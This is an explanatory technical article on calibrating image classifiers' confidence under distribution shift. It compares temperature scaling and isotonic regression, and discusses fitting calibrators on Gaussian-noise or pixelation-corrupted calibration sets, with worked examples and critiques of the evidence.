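# Simulating distribution shift in calibration data, and whether the gains transfer to unseen shifts

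## What is calibration, and why does it fail when the data change?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as chest X-rays into healthy and diseased. Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the answers are right. If a classifier makes a thousand predictions at 80% and about 800 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. Calibration matters when people act on the probabilities, for instance when a hospital sends scans with low-confidence predictions to a radiologist and accepts the classifier's answers for the rest.

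Large neural networks tend to give probabilities that are too high. The usual fix is to take labelled data held out from training (the calibration set), compare the network's probabilities with its share of correct answers, and fit a simple function that adjusts the probabilities to match. This function is called a post-hoc calibrator, and it leaves the network's weights unchanged. It works well on data like the calibration set, but much less well once the data change, for example when a lens gets dirty or a hospital buys a new scanner. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (Tomani, Gruber and colleagues, 2020) proposed deliberately damaging the calibration set before fitting the function. It remains an open question whether a function fitted on one artificial kind of damage also helps with changes that nobody simulated.

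### From raw scores to confidence

For each input, a network with *K* classes first computes *K* raw scores, called logits, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The model predicts the class with the largest logit, and that class's softmax probability is the confidence. If two classes have logits 4 and 1, the confidence is 0.953. Logits of 10 and 7 would give the same confidence, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

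Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as the condition that, among predictions with confidence *p*, a share *p* is correct, for every *p* from 0 to 1:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

This probability is defined over a particular distribution of inputs and labels, so calibration is a property of a model and a distribution together. The same network can be well calibrated on one stream of images and badly calibrated on another. Plotting accuracy against confidence gives the calibration curve for a given distribution. A perfectly calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal, and a curve below the diagonal means the model is overconfident.

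Work from 2005 found that neural networks gave fairly trustworthy probabilities on two-class problems, but Guo and colleagues found that the deeper networks of their day did not. They offer a plausible explanation but don't claim to have proved it. Once a network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by raising the network's confidence on those examples. The extra confidence then carries over to new inputs, which the network gets wrong more often.

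### Measuring the error

The standard measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts *n* predictions into *M* bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. Sixty have confidence 0.9, and 80% of those are right, a gap of 0.10. Forty have confidence 0.6, and 55% of those are right, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, an ECE of 0.08 could come from an overconfident model or an underconfident one.

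The choice of bins affects the result. Wide bins can hide errors. If half the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.82, half have 0.98, and 90% of each half are right, the two errors of 0.08 cancel and the bin looks perfectly calibrated. Very narrow bins can inflate the error, because a bin with four predictions can only have an accuracy of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and this noise adds to the sum as if it were miscalibration. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while other researchers prefer bins with equal numbers of predictions. A difference of a few thousandths between two methods may be due more to the bins than to the methods.

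Two other scores avoid bins. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct class, 0 for the rest), so it measures accuracy as well as calibration. The negative log-likelihood, or log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class, so it is very large for confident mistakes. Both are proper scores, meaning that, in expectation, no forecast does better than the true probabilities. ECE lacks this property. For example, a weather service that forecasts the yearly average chance of rain every day has an ECE near zero, but its forecasts are useless. Because ECE is not proper, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that act as judges, relies mainly on the Brier score and log loss and keeps ECE as a secondary check.

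### Correcting a trained model

Temperature scaling (TS) divides every logit by a single number *T* before the softmax. In the earlier two-class example, where the gap between the logits is 3, *T* = 1 leaves the confidence at 0.953. *T* = 2 shrinks the gap to 1.5 and lowers the confidence to 0.818, while *T* = 0.5 widens the gap to 6 and raises the confidence to 0.998. Changing *T* doesn't change which logit is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

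To find *T*, the engineer runs the network on the calibration set and picks the value that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on its labels. If every image in that set produced a logit gap of 3, and the network got 82% of them right, the best value would be very close to 2, because the network's confidence would then match its accuracy. Real images produce different gaps, so the chosen *T* is a compromise among them.

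Although temperature scaling is simple, it works very well when the data don't change. Guo and colleagues found that it cut the ECE of a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, from 16.5% to 1.3%. On ImageNet, which has ordinary photographs in 1,000 classes, it cut the ECE of a 152-layer network from 5.5% to 1.9%. More elaborate functions often did worse. Matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a full matrix of fitted numbers, raised the CIFAR-100 network's ECE to 25.5% because its many parameters overfit the small calibration set.

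Isotonic regression (IR) uses least squares to fit a step function from confidence to accuracy, assuming only that the function never decreases. For example, five equal groups of predictions might have confidences of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and accuracies of 45, 58, 55, 70 and 82%. Because accuracy falls from 58% to 55%, IR merges those two groups and assigns both 56.5%. The other groups keep their own accuracies. IR can follow a calibration curve that no single temperature could match, but it needs more data.

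With many classes, ordinary isotonic regression fits a separate non-decreasing function for each class, treating each as a yes-or-no question, and then rescales the results to sum to one. This can change the predicted class. If a network gives 0.50 to "cat" and 0.40 to "dog", and the cat function lowers 0.50 to 0.40 while the dog function raises 0.40 to 0.45, the prediction changes from cat to dog. In *Mix-n-Match* (2020), Zhang and colleagues sought a method that preserves accuracy, needs only modest data and is flexible, a combination they found in no existing method. Their accuracy-preserving version of isotonic regression, IRM, pools the probabilities of all classes into one yes-or-no data set and fits a single non-decreasing function to it, with a tiny added slope to prevent ties. Applying this same function to every class before rescaling preserves the order of the classes.

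*Mix-n-Match* also introduced ensemble temperature scaling (ETS), a weighted average of three sets of probabilities:

$$p_{\text{ETS}} = w_1\,\text{softmax}(z/T) + w_2\,\text{softmax}(z) + w_3\,\tfrac{1}{K}$$

The first term is the temperature-scaled output, the second is the original output, and the third gives every class the same probability. The weights are non-negative, sum to one, and are fitted along with *T*. With a logit gap of 3, *T* = 2 and weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the confidence is about 0.78. None of the three terms can reverse the order of two classes, so ETS doesn't change the accuracy either.

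All of this assumes that the training, calibration and test data come from the same distribution, as Guo and colleagues state explicitly.

### Ways in which data change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained and calibrated on and the data it receives in use. The shifts that matter most here leave the labelling task unchanged. For example, the correct label for a foggy photograph of a dog is still "dog". Statisticians call it covariate shift when the inputs change in this way but the relation between input and label stays the same.

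Synthetic corruptions are the easiest shifts to study. A researcher runs an algorithm that adds noise or blur to an existing test image. The image keeps its label, the researcher can adjust the strength of the corruption, and the original is available for comparison. Natural shifts arise when somebody collects new data under different conditions. ObjectNet, for example, contains 50,000 photographs of household objects against unusual backgrounds, rotated, or from odd viewpoints, and 113 of its 313 classes also occur in ImageNet. In medicine, the change may be a different scanner or a different staining protocol for tissue samples. The mix of classes often changes at the same time, as when a clinic sees more disease than the hospital that supplied the training data, and then the shift is no longer only in the inputs.

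A change of domain replaces the kind of image, as when a model trained on photographs is given sketches or paintings of the same objects. Domain changes are not sharply separated from natural changes, and Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) count both as real-world shift in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They also point out that most studies of calibration under shift have used only synthetic corruptions, and that findings on these do not always hold for more realistic changes. Unrelated images, such as a picture of a house number shown to an animal classifier, are a separate case because they have no correct label, so every confident answer is wrong.

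Most of the synthetic evidence comes from two benchmarks in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). One of them, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images at five severities each, producing 75 corrupted versions of each image.

| Group | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
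| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each type of corruption imitates something that happens to real pictures. Gaussian noise can appear in poor light, motion blur when the camera moves quickly, and frost when ice forms on the lens. Where possible, the algorithm also varies the corruption between images, so that each has different fog, for example. CIFAR-10-C applies the same types of corruption to CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich added one extra type per group for further experiments, which is why some studies count 16 or 19 types.

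Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C for testing and asked researchers not to train networks on it. Fitting a calibrator on some of the corruptions and testing it on the rest arguably conflicts with that request. The corruptions also overlap more than the list suggests. Three are types of noise and four are types of blur. Every image was also saved as a lightly compressed JPEG, so even images corrupted with Gaussian noise have some JPEG compression, which is itself one of the listed corruptions.

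### Why a correction fitted on clean data becomes overconfident

When image quality drops, a network's accuracy falls more than its confidence does. The imaginary network from earlier had a logit gap of 3 and an accuracy of 82% on clean images, and fitting gave *T* = 2, which corrected its confidence almost exactly. Suppose blurring the images shrinks the typical gap to 2.4 and lowers the accuracy to 60%. With *T* still at 2, the confidence is 0.77, which is 17 percentage points too high. Without correction it would be 0.92, so the old temperature still helps, but it removes only about half of the overconfidence.

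Matching confidence to accuracy on the blurred images would take a temperature of about 5.9. The same temperature would lower confidence on clean images to 0.62, although 82% of those predictions are right. No single value of *T* works for both, and the engineer who fitted it on clean data had no reason to choose anything other than 2.

More flexible calibrators have the same problem. Isotonic regression replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed at that confidence in the clean calibration set. Blur makes this mapping wrong by lowering the accuracy at a given confidence: predictions at 0.9 are right 80% of the time on clean images, but perhaps 60% of the time on blurred ones. The mapping would still be correct if blur only moved predictions from high confidence to low and left the accuracy at each level unchanged. Training determined how large the logits are on clean images, but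 nothing in that process ties their size on a foggy image to the chance of a correct answer.

Tomani and colleagues fitted calibrators on clean CIFAR-10 images, confirmed that calibration improved on a clean test set, and then sheared the test images in nine steps until accuracy was no better than guessing. As the shear grew, the networks' probabilities spread more evenly across the classes, so confidence fell. ECE still rose for every calibrator, because confidence fell less than accuracy did.

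Recalibrating a network on clean data can make its calibration worse on shifted data. Tomani and colleagues averaged ECE over the ImageNet corruptions for seven networks. For a ResNet-50, temperature scaling fitted on clean data lowered the average from 0.130 to 0.049, although isotonic regression raised it to 0.142. For the small network MobileNetV2, temperature scaling raised it from 0.063 to 0.143. The likely explanation is that MobileNetV2 was underconfident on clean images, so the fit chose a temperature below 1 to raise its confidence, but its original, lower confidence had better matched its accuracy on corrupted images.

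### The benchmark that established the problem

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of this kind. It covered seven ways of obtaining probabilities from a network. Three were the plain softmax, temperature scaling on a clean validation set, and an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting points (ten in most of the experiments). The other four used either dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and averages the results, or approximate Bayesian inference, throughout the network or only in its last layer. The data were handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, newsgroup posts and online advertisements. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the shifted data came from the corruption benchmarks, with 16 types of corruption at five severities, giving 80 damaged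 versions of each test set. For the advertisements, the researchers replaced a growing share of the input categories with random ones.

Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the shift increased. Good calibration on the unchanged test set did not usually carry over to the shifted data. Each row below gives the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of ECE across the shifted test sets.

| Data | Method | 25% | 50% | 75% |
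|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | no correction | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10 | temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10 | ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | no correction | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet | temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| ImageNet | ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Advertisements | no correction | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
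| Advertisements | temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Advertisements | ensemble | 0.044 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

Temperature scaling still helps on shifted photographs, where it gives a lower calibration error than no correction at each of the three points. But in the worst quarter of the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the error is still at least 0.180. Guo and colleagues measured less than 0.01 for temperature-scaled networks on clean CIFAR-10 images, though they used other architectures, so the comparison is rough. On the advertisements, temperature scaling gives a higher calibration error than no correction at every point, and its Brier score is also worse.

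Ensembles performed best on most measures, though they hardly improved the ECE on advertisements. They also multiply the computation needed for training and for each prediction by the number of networks, which is a large part of why correcting a single network after training is appealing.

Networks newer than those Ovadia and colleagues tested also lose calibration when the data shift. Roschewitz and colleagues, who trained 420 models on eight image tasks, still treat shift as a major problem for calibration. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 pretrained image encoders on satellite and aerial pictures and found that temperature scaling could not offset the loss of calibration as simulated cloud and other damage increased. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) describes the same failure in networks that work on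 graphs (sets of linked items), including with calibrators designed for such networks.

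## How can random noise stand in for an unknown shift?

Labelled examples of a shift rarely exist before it happens, so an engineer usually can't fit a calibrator to it directly. Tomani and colleagues (CVPR 2021) instead add random noise to the images in a clean calibration set and fit the calibrator on the noisy images. They use ten noise strengths, from almost none to enough to destroy the picture. They intend the noise to stand in for shifts in general rather than to imitate a particular one.

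### Building the noisy calibration set

The procedure needs a trained network, a labelled calibration set and the number of classes *C*.

1. Measure the network's accuracy on the clean calibration set. Set ten target accuracies at equal distances, from chance (1/*C*) up to the clean accuracy.
2. Start with the lowest target. Add an independent random number to every pixel of every image, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and variance ε. Run the network on the noisy images and measure its accuracy.
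3. Change ε and repeat until the accuracy reaches the target. Save the noisy images with their original labels.
4. Go to the next target, using the ε just found as the starting point for the new search.
5. After the tenth target, pool the ten noisy copies of the calibration set and fit a calibrator on the pool in the usual way.

In symbols, target number *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{1}{C} + \frac{i-1}{9}\left(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}} - \frac{1}{C}\right), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 10$$

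For a network with ten classes and a clean accuracy of 0.91, the targets run from 0.10 to 0.91 in steps of 0.09. The last target needs almost no noise, so about a tenth of the pool is clean images. A calibration set of 5,000 images grows to 50,000. The targets average 0.505, so the network gets about half of the pool wrong, compared with 9% of the clean images. With more classes, chance accuracy is lower and the share of mistakes is higher. Tomani and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 74.5% for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The targets would then average 0.373, and about 63% of the pool's predictions would be wrong.

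Each image keeps its original label even when the noise makes it unrecognisable. If a network classifies static as a frog with 60% confidence, but such predictions are right 10% of the time, the calibrator needs these cases in its data to lower that confidence.

The search for ε uses the Nelder-Mead method, which compares the results of a few trial values and moves towards the better ones. It needs no derivatives, which suits accuracy because a count of right answers changes in small jumps as ε changes. As printed, the algorithm minimises the accuracy minus the target, which would push the accuracy as low as possible at every level, so the intended quantity must be the absolute gap between the two. The lowest target also has no unique solution. Once the network is reduced to guessing, adding noise no longer lowers its accuracy, so the variance found there depends on where the search began.

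Tomani and colleagues add the suffix "-P" to the name of a calibrator fitted on the noisy pool. TS-P is temperature scaling fitted this way, and IR-P is isotonic regression fitted the same way. The method doesn't change the calibrators themselves, so it works with any of them.

A calibrator with a single parameter can't be set correctly for every noise level at once. The imaginary network from earlier needed a temperature of 2 on clean images and 5.9 on blurred ones. Fitting one temperature on equal numbers of both gives about 2.85. The confidence is then 8 percentage points too low on clean images (0.74) and 10 points too high on blurred ones (0.70).

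Isotonic regression is more flexible, but it also averages over the noise levels at each confidence. Suppose the pool contains 1,000 predictions at confidence 0.9, with 700 from lightly damaged images and 300 from heavily damaged ones. If 80% of the first group and 40% of the second are right, isotonic regression assigns all 1,000 a confidence of 0.68.

### Why accuracy sets the noise level

The same noise damages some networks far more than others. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) compared two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, one trained normally and one trained on noisy images. Gaussian noise cut the first network's accuracy from 76% to 45%, but the second's only from 74% to 70%. A calibration set with this amount of noise would represent a severe shift for the first network and a mild one for the second. Adjusting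 the noise until accuracy falls to a chosen level avoids this problem, but the engineer has to repeat the search for every new network and data set.

Tomani and Buettner (2020), in *Towards Trustworthy Predictions from Deep Neural Networks with Fast Adversarial Calibration*, used fixed steps in a related training method posted the same month. The method moves every pixel in whichever direction raises the network's loss, by an amount drawn from 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.45, and penalises gaps between confidence and accuracy on the altered images. Fixed steps are reasonable there because the network keeps changing during training, so a level tuned to its accuracy would soon be out of date.

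Spacing the targets evenly assumes that shifts severe enough to reduce the network to guessing will be as common as mild ones. If a new camera lowers the accuracy from 91% to 85%, only 15% of the network's predictions are wrong, compared with half of those in the pool. A temperature fitted on the pool would then probably lower confidence too much.

### The central limit argument

Tomani and colleagues argue for Gaussian noise because neither the direction nor the size of a shift is known in advance. An image made of *D* numbers can shift in any of 2^*D* directions, even counting only whether each number goes up or down. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so *D* is 3,072 and 2^*D* has 925 digits. No list of simulated shifts could cover every combination of direction and size, so Tomani and colleagues propose sampling both at random.

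The argument for using Gaussian noise relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the sum of many independent random quantities is approximately Gaussian, as long as no small group of them dominates. If a complex real-world shift amounts to many random changes added to the image, Gaussian noise should approximate it.

The main text and the algorithm describe slightly different procedures. In the main text, each image gets a random direction and one of the ten noise levels, and a Gaussian sets the size of the change. The algorithm draws no direction and applies all ten levels to every image. Leaving out the direction makes no difference if each pixel gets its own random size, because randomly flipping the sign of a mean-zero Gaussian doesn't change its distribution. Using ten copies of each image should make the fit more stable than using one, but the copies provide less information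 than 50,000 different photographs would, because they all come from the same 5,000.

The theorem is a weak basis for the method. It concerns many independent changes that add up, whereas a rotation or a new background is one large change whose effect on each pixel depends on the picture. Even when many small changes add up, they needn't produce independent noise in each pixel. If hundreds of faint, soft-edged shadows fall across a photograph, the total darkening at any one pixel is roughly Gaussian, but neighbouring pixels darken together, so the result looks cloudy rather than grainy. The sum approaches *N*(0, Σ), where the covariance matrix Σ describes how the pixels vary together. The algorithm uses *N*(0, ε*I*), the special case in which every pixel varies independently.

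Random noise also has little in common with any particular shift. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, with the cosine of the angle between them typically about 1/√3072, or 0.018. Almost all of the noise therefore moves the picture in directions unrelated to, say, fog. Tomani and Buettner, who also co-wrote the noise paper, start with the same 2^*D* directions but reach the opposite conclusion, that inputs from a random direction are unlikely to represent shifted data in general. They give this as a reason for moving images in the direction that raises the loss.

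### Noise and fog are different kinds of damage

Yin and colleagues studied this experimentally using Fourier analysis, which breaks an image, or a change to an image, into wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad, gradual variations, and high frequencies are fine detail. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all frequencies. Fog and loss of contrast mostly affect the low ones, and many kinds of blur mostly affect the high ones.

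Training on images with Gaussian noise helped against some kinds of damage and hurt against others. On CIFAR-10, this training raised accuracy under shot noise from 68% to 92%, but lowered it from 90% to 72% under fog and from 82% to 57% under reduced contrast. This suggests that independent pixel noise is not a good substitute for shifts in general.

Choosing a better Σ, so that the noise varies across the image as fog does, may not rescue the central limit argument. Yin and colleagues tried something close to this by training a network on Gaussian "fog noise" with the same typical strength as fog at every frequency. Accuracy on images with the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%, so matching the frequencies was evidently not enough to reproduce fog's effect on a network.

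These experiments changed the networks' weights and measured accuracy. A post-hoc calibrator doesn't change the weights, so fitting it on noise can't make the network worse at recognising objects in fog. The results are evidence against the claim that noise resembles other shifts, but the calibration method could still work without that resemblance.

### Similar confidence instead of similar images

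A calibrator receives only the network's logits or probabilities, not the image. Noisy and rotated images look different but can need the same correction if the network is right equally often on both at the same original confidence.

Suppose the network is right on 45% of the noisy images where its confidence is 0.7. If it is also right on 45% of the rotated images at that confidence, lowering 0.7 to 0.45 is correct for both. If it is right on 60% of those rotated images, the same correction lowers its confidence by 15 points too many. We can only find out which case holds by experimenting on other shifts, because the central limit theorem describes pixels, not the network's mistakes.

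Tomani and colleagues tested whether noise works better than a mix of familiar corruptions. They fitted calibrators for a VGG19 network on CIFAR-10 images damaged with speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation. They then measured ECE on nine geometric changes, including rotation, shear and zoom, and compared the results with those from calibrators fitted with Gaussian noise. Without correction, the ECE was 0.323.

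| Calibrator | Fitted on clean images | Fitted with four corruptions | Fitted on the Gaussian noise pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS | 0.158 | 0.102 | 0.053 |
| ETS | 0.152 | 0.096 | 0.057 |
| IR | 0.176 | 0.127 | 0.049 |
| IRM | 0.167 | 0.114 | 0.044 |

Gaussian noise gave the lowest error for every calibrator, and Tomani and colleagues conclude that it can represent generic shift. But the experiment covers one network and one data set, and the result may be due to the amount of damage as well as its type. They increased the geometric changes in ten steps until the network's accuracy fell to chance or the change reached its limit, such as a 90-degree rotation. The noise pool was designed to cover a similar range, from clean accuracy down to chance.

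They describe no such tuning for the four corruptions, which were probably milder. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, a network with ordinary training correctly classified 73% of CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian blur and 70% with speckle noise, averaged over five severities. Accuracy on the noise pool averages about 50%. Tuning the corruptions to the same ten target accuracies would separate the effect of the type of damage from that of its amount.

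Tomani was later more cautious. In *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (2023), Tomani, Waseda and colleagues wrote that perturbing the calibration set relies on a strong assumption about future shifts, which may not always hold. They warned that methods that use simulated or additional data might work only for a narrow range of shifts and could worsen calibration on unchanged data.

### Choosing a calibrator

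Tomani and colleagues recommend IR-P or TS-IR-P when the calibration set is large enough and calibration on unchanged data matters. TS-IR, from *Mix-n-Match*, applies temperature scaling and then isotonic regression. They suspect that temperature scaling, with one parameter, and ETS, with four, are too inflexible to fit every level of damage at once. They recommend IRM-P or ETS-P if the predicted classes must stay the same or if the main concern is data very far from the training data.

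*Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* gives no minimum size for the calibration set. It reports that IR-P can lose substantial accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the set is small. However, the accuracy axis of the plot in its supplementary material runs only from 85% to 86%, so the loss there is at most about one percentage point.

The risk is probably greater with many classes, because ordinary isotonic regression fits a separate function for each. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues used 12,500 ImageNet images for calibration, an average of 12.5 per class, and making ten noisy copies adds no new photographs. IRM-P needs less data because it fits a single function for all classes, but Tomani and colleagues found that its calibration error was higher than IR-P's, especially under small shifts.

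## How can one image corruption stand in for many?

Tomani and colleagues chose Gaussian noise to represent shifts in general. Salvador, Voleti, Iannantuono and Oberman (2021) instead used pixelation, a familiar digital corruption from ImageNet-C that shrinks a picture and enlarges it again so that it breaks up into blocks. In a paper first titled *Improved Predictive Uncertainty using Corruption-based Calibration*, they damaged the calibration set with pixelation alone and applied the resulting correction to images with other kinds of damage.

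The two proposed methods use pixelated images as a surrogate for shifted data that isn't available yet. Surrogate Temperature Scaling (STS) fits one temperature on clean and pixelated images together. Surrogate Adaptive Calibration (SAC) fits six temperatures and chooses among them using unlabelled images from where the classifier is deployed.

### Six sets, and one temperature or six

Both methods start with *n* labelled images and make five extra copies of each, one for every severity of pixelation in the benchmark. Write *c*ₛ(*x*) for image *x* at severity *s*, with *c*₀(*x*) = *x* for the clean original. The six calibration sets are

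$$D_s = \{(c_s(x_i),\, y_i) : i = 1, \dots, n\}, \qquad s = 0, 1, \dots, 5$$

As with the noisy pool, every copy keeps its original label.

STS pools the six sets and picks the temperature with the lowest negative log-likelihood on the pool. If *z*(*x*) stands for the network's logits on image *x*, then

$$T_{\text{STS}} = \arg\min_T \; -\frac{1}{6n}\sum_{s=0}^{5}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z(c_s(x_i))}{T}\right)_{y_i}$$

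This is the same procedure as TS-P, with five levels of pixelation plus the clean images in place of ten levels of noise.

SAC keeps the sets apart. It fits a temperature *T*ₛ on each one in the usual way and records the network's mean confidence on it, before any correction:

$$\mu_s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_k \, p_k(c_s(x_i))$$

Once the classifier is in use, the engineer collects a batch of test images, computes the same average μ_test on them, and uses the temperature from the set with the closest mean:

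$$s^* = \arg\min_s |\mu_{\text{test}} - \mu_s|, \qquad T_{\text{SAC}} = T_{s^*}$$

Computing μ_test requires only the network's outputs, so the test images don't need labels. As with ordinary temperature scaling, the predicted classes stay the same.

To keep the arithmetic simple, this invented example uses a network that has two classes and gives every image in a set the same logit gap. The temperature listed for each set in the table then makes the network's confidence on that set equal to its accuracy.

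| Calibration set | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 0.95 | 90% | 1.34 |
| severity 1 | 0.92 | 84% | 1.47 |
| severity 2 | 0.88 | 77% | 1.65 |
| severity 3 | 0.83 | 70% | 1.87 |
| severity 4 | 0.77 | 63% | 2.27 |
| severity 5 | 0.70 | 57% | 3.00 |

Fitting one temperature on all six sets gives about 1.61, and STS uses that value for every image. On clean images, it lowers the confidence to 0.86, which is 4 percentage points too low. On the most heavily pixelated images, the resulting confidence is 0.63, which is 6 points too high.

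Suppose the network's mean confidence on a batch of foggy images is 0.84. The closest value in the table is 0.83, at severity 3, so SAC uses that severity's temperature, 1.87, which lowers the mean confidence to 0.71. STS would lower it to 0.74, and the temperature fitted on clean images would lower it only to 0.78. Which is best depends on the network's accuracy in fog, which SAC does not measure. If the network is right 71% of the time, SAC's confidence is correct. If fog lowers the network's confidence without causing many more mistakes, and it is right 80% of the time, SAC's confidence is 9 points too low and the clean temperature would have been better.

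### What SAC needs from the test images

Once an engineer has fitted STS, its temperature stays fixed after deployment, and it works as well on a single image as on a million. SAC needs a batch of test images before it can correct any confidence, and all the images in the batch should have the same shift. A hospital with a new scanner could meet this requirement by averaging the confidences on its first hundred scans, but it would be much harder for a website that accepts photographs from anyone.

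If a batch mixes shifts, its mean confidence may not represent any of them. Suppose half of the images come from a clean lens and half from a lens as bad as severity 5 in the table. The mean confidence is 0.825, so SAC again uses 1.87. The clean half then gets a confidence of 0.83, though 90% of its predictions are right, and the damaged half gets 0.61, though only 57% are. The average error is nearly 6 points, slightly worse than with STS, which doesn't use the batch. Sorting the images by camera first would solve the problem, since SAC would then use 1.34 for the clean half and 3.00 for the damaged half.

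The batch can be fairly small. If the confidences of individual images have a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean of 100 images has a standard error of 0.02, compared with 0.05 for 16 images. In the fog example, a sample mean 0.02 too high would lead SAC to choose a temperature of 1.65 instead of 1.87. That changes the corrected confidence by only about 2 points, because neighbouring sets have similar temperatures.

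Salvador and colleagues tried the matching on the full test set and on only 100 test images. In *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble*, Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023) tested a related method that relies on the same average. They computed this average on batches of 16, 64, 128, 256 and 512 images, and batches of 64 or more gave an ECE similar to that of the full test set.

An earlier version of the work compared a Multi-Image method, which selects a calibration set by mean confidence as SAC does, with a Single Image method that needs no batch. The Single Image method takes a weighted combination of all six corrections, with weights that depend on the model's confidence on that one image. The Multi-Image method did better in most cases, which Salvador and colleagues attribute to the extra information that more images give about the shift.

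The Single Image method also has a more basic limit. An image's original confidence determines both the weights and the output of each of the six corrections, so the combined result is a fixed function of confidence. A foggy image and a clear one that both start at 0.8 therefore get the same corrected value. Only information from outside the image, such as the mean of its batch, can separate the two cases.

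### A shift in the outputs instead of the images

SAC depends on a conjecture by Salvador and colleagues that a shift in the model's outputs can imitate a shift in the data. If they are right, an engineer can correct the network's confidence on images with a new kind of corruption by using images without it, as long as the network's confidences on both sets have similar distributions.

They illustrate this with pixelation and elastic distortion, which stretches and squeezes small regions of a picture. The two look different, but stronger pixelation changes the distribution of the network's confidences, and at some severity that distribution may come close to the one for elastically distorted images. They conjecture that the same correction then works for both.

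The earlier version of the work tested the idea with reduced contrast instead of pixelation. Salvador and colleagues applied elastic distortion at severity 4 to CIFAR-10 test images. They then corrected the network's confidence on these images in six ways, using calibration sets with progressively lower contrast. The calibration error was lowest with the set whose mean confidence was closest to that of the distorted images. They describe this result as typical.

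Two details differ from SAC. The corrections used bins instead of temperatures, replacing each confidence with the accuracy observed at that level. Each damaged set also included all the clean images, so it contained 5,000 originals and 5,000 corrupted copies. This moves the set's mean confidence halfway back to the clean mean. In the invented table, a half-and-half set at severity 5 would have a mean confidence of 0.825 instead of 0.70, so a batch with a mean of 0.70 would have no close match.

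The difference between two means is a crude measure of how far apart two distributions are. A batch with every image at 0.83 confidence has the same mean as one with half the images at 0.99 and half at 0.67, though the two could need quite different corrections. To check whether the measure is still informative, Salvador and colleagues compared the uncorrected ECE for every corruption at every severity with the gap between the network's mean confidence on the test images and on its training data. Larger gaps went with higher ECE. The correlation was strongest for the plain network, which also gained the most from their correction, and weakest for the network with dropout, which gained the least.

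This evidence is encouraging but indirect. Stronger corruption both moves the mean and raises the error, so the two would be correlated even if matching by the mean often selected the wrong set. The dropout network also started with a lower calibration error, so it had less room to improve.

Some shifts hardly affect the mean confidence. Zou and colleagues give a possible example in adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an image that make a network give a wrong answer, often with high confidence. If the mean on such a batch stayed at 0.95, SAC would use the clean temperature even though nearly every answer was wrong. The mean can also move for reasons unrelated to image quality. A clinic that sees mostly difficult cases would have a low mean confidence even with the original scanner and perfect images, and SAC would treat its scans as damaged.

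### Temperatures in between

SAC can assign only six different temperatures. In the invented example, a batch with a mean of 0.854 gets a temperature of 1.87, and a batch with a mean of 0.856 gets 1.65. Any batch with a mean below 0.70 gets 3.00, however bad the images are.

Setting the temperature as a function of the shift's intensity would avoid these jumps. Zhang takes this approach in *Surrogate Based Post-hoc Calibration for Distributional Shift*, which reports from a small experiment that the best temperature is strongly correlated with the intensity of the shift. Zhang trains a model to predict the temperature from the intensity. Here "surrogate" means this model rather than a set of damaged images.

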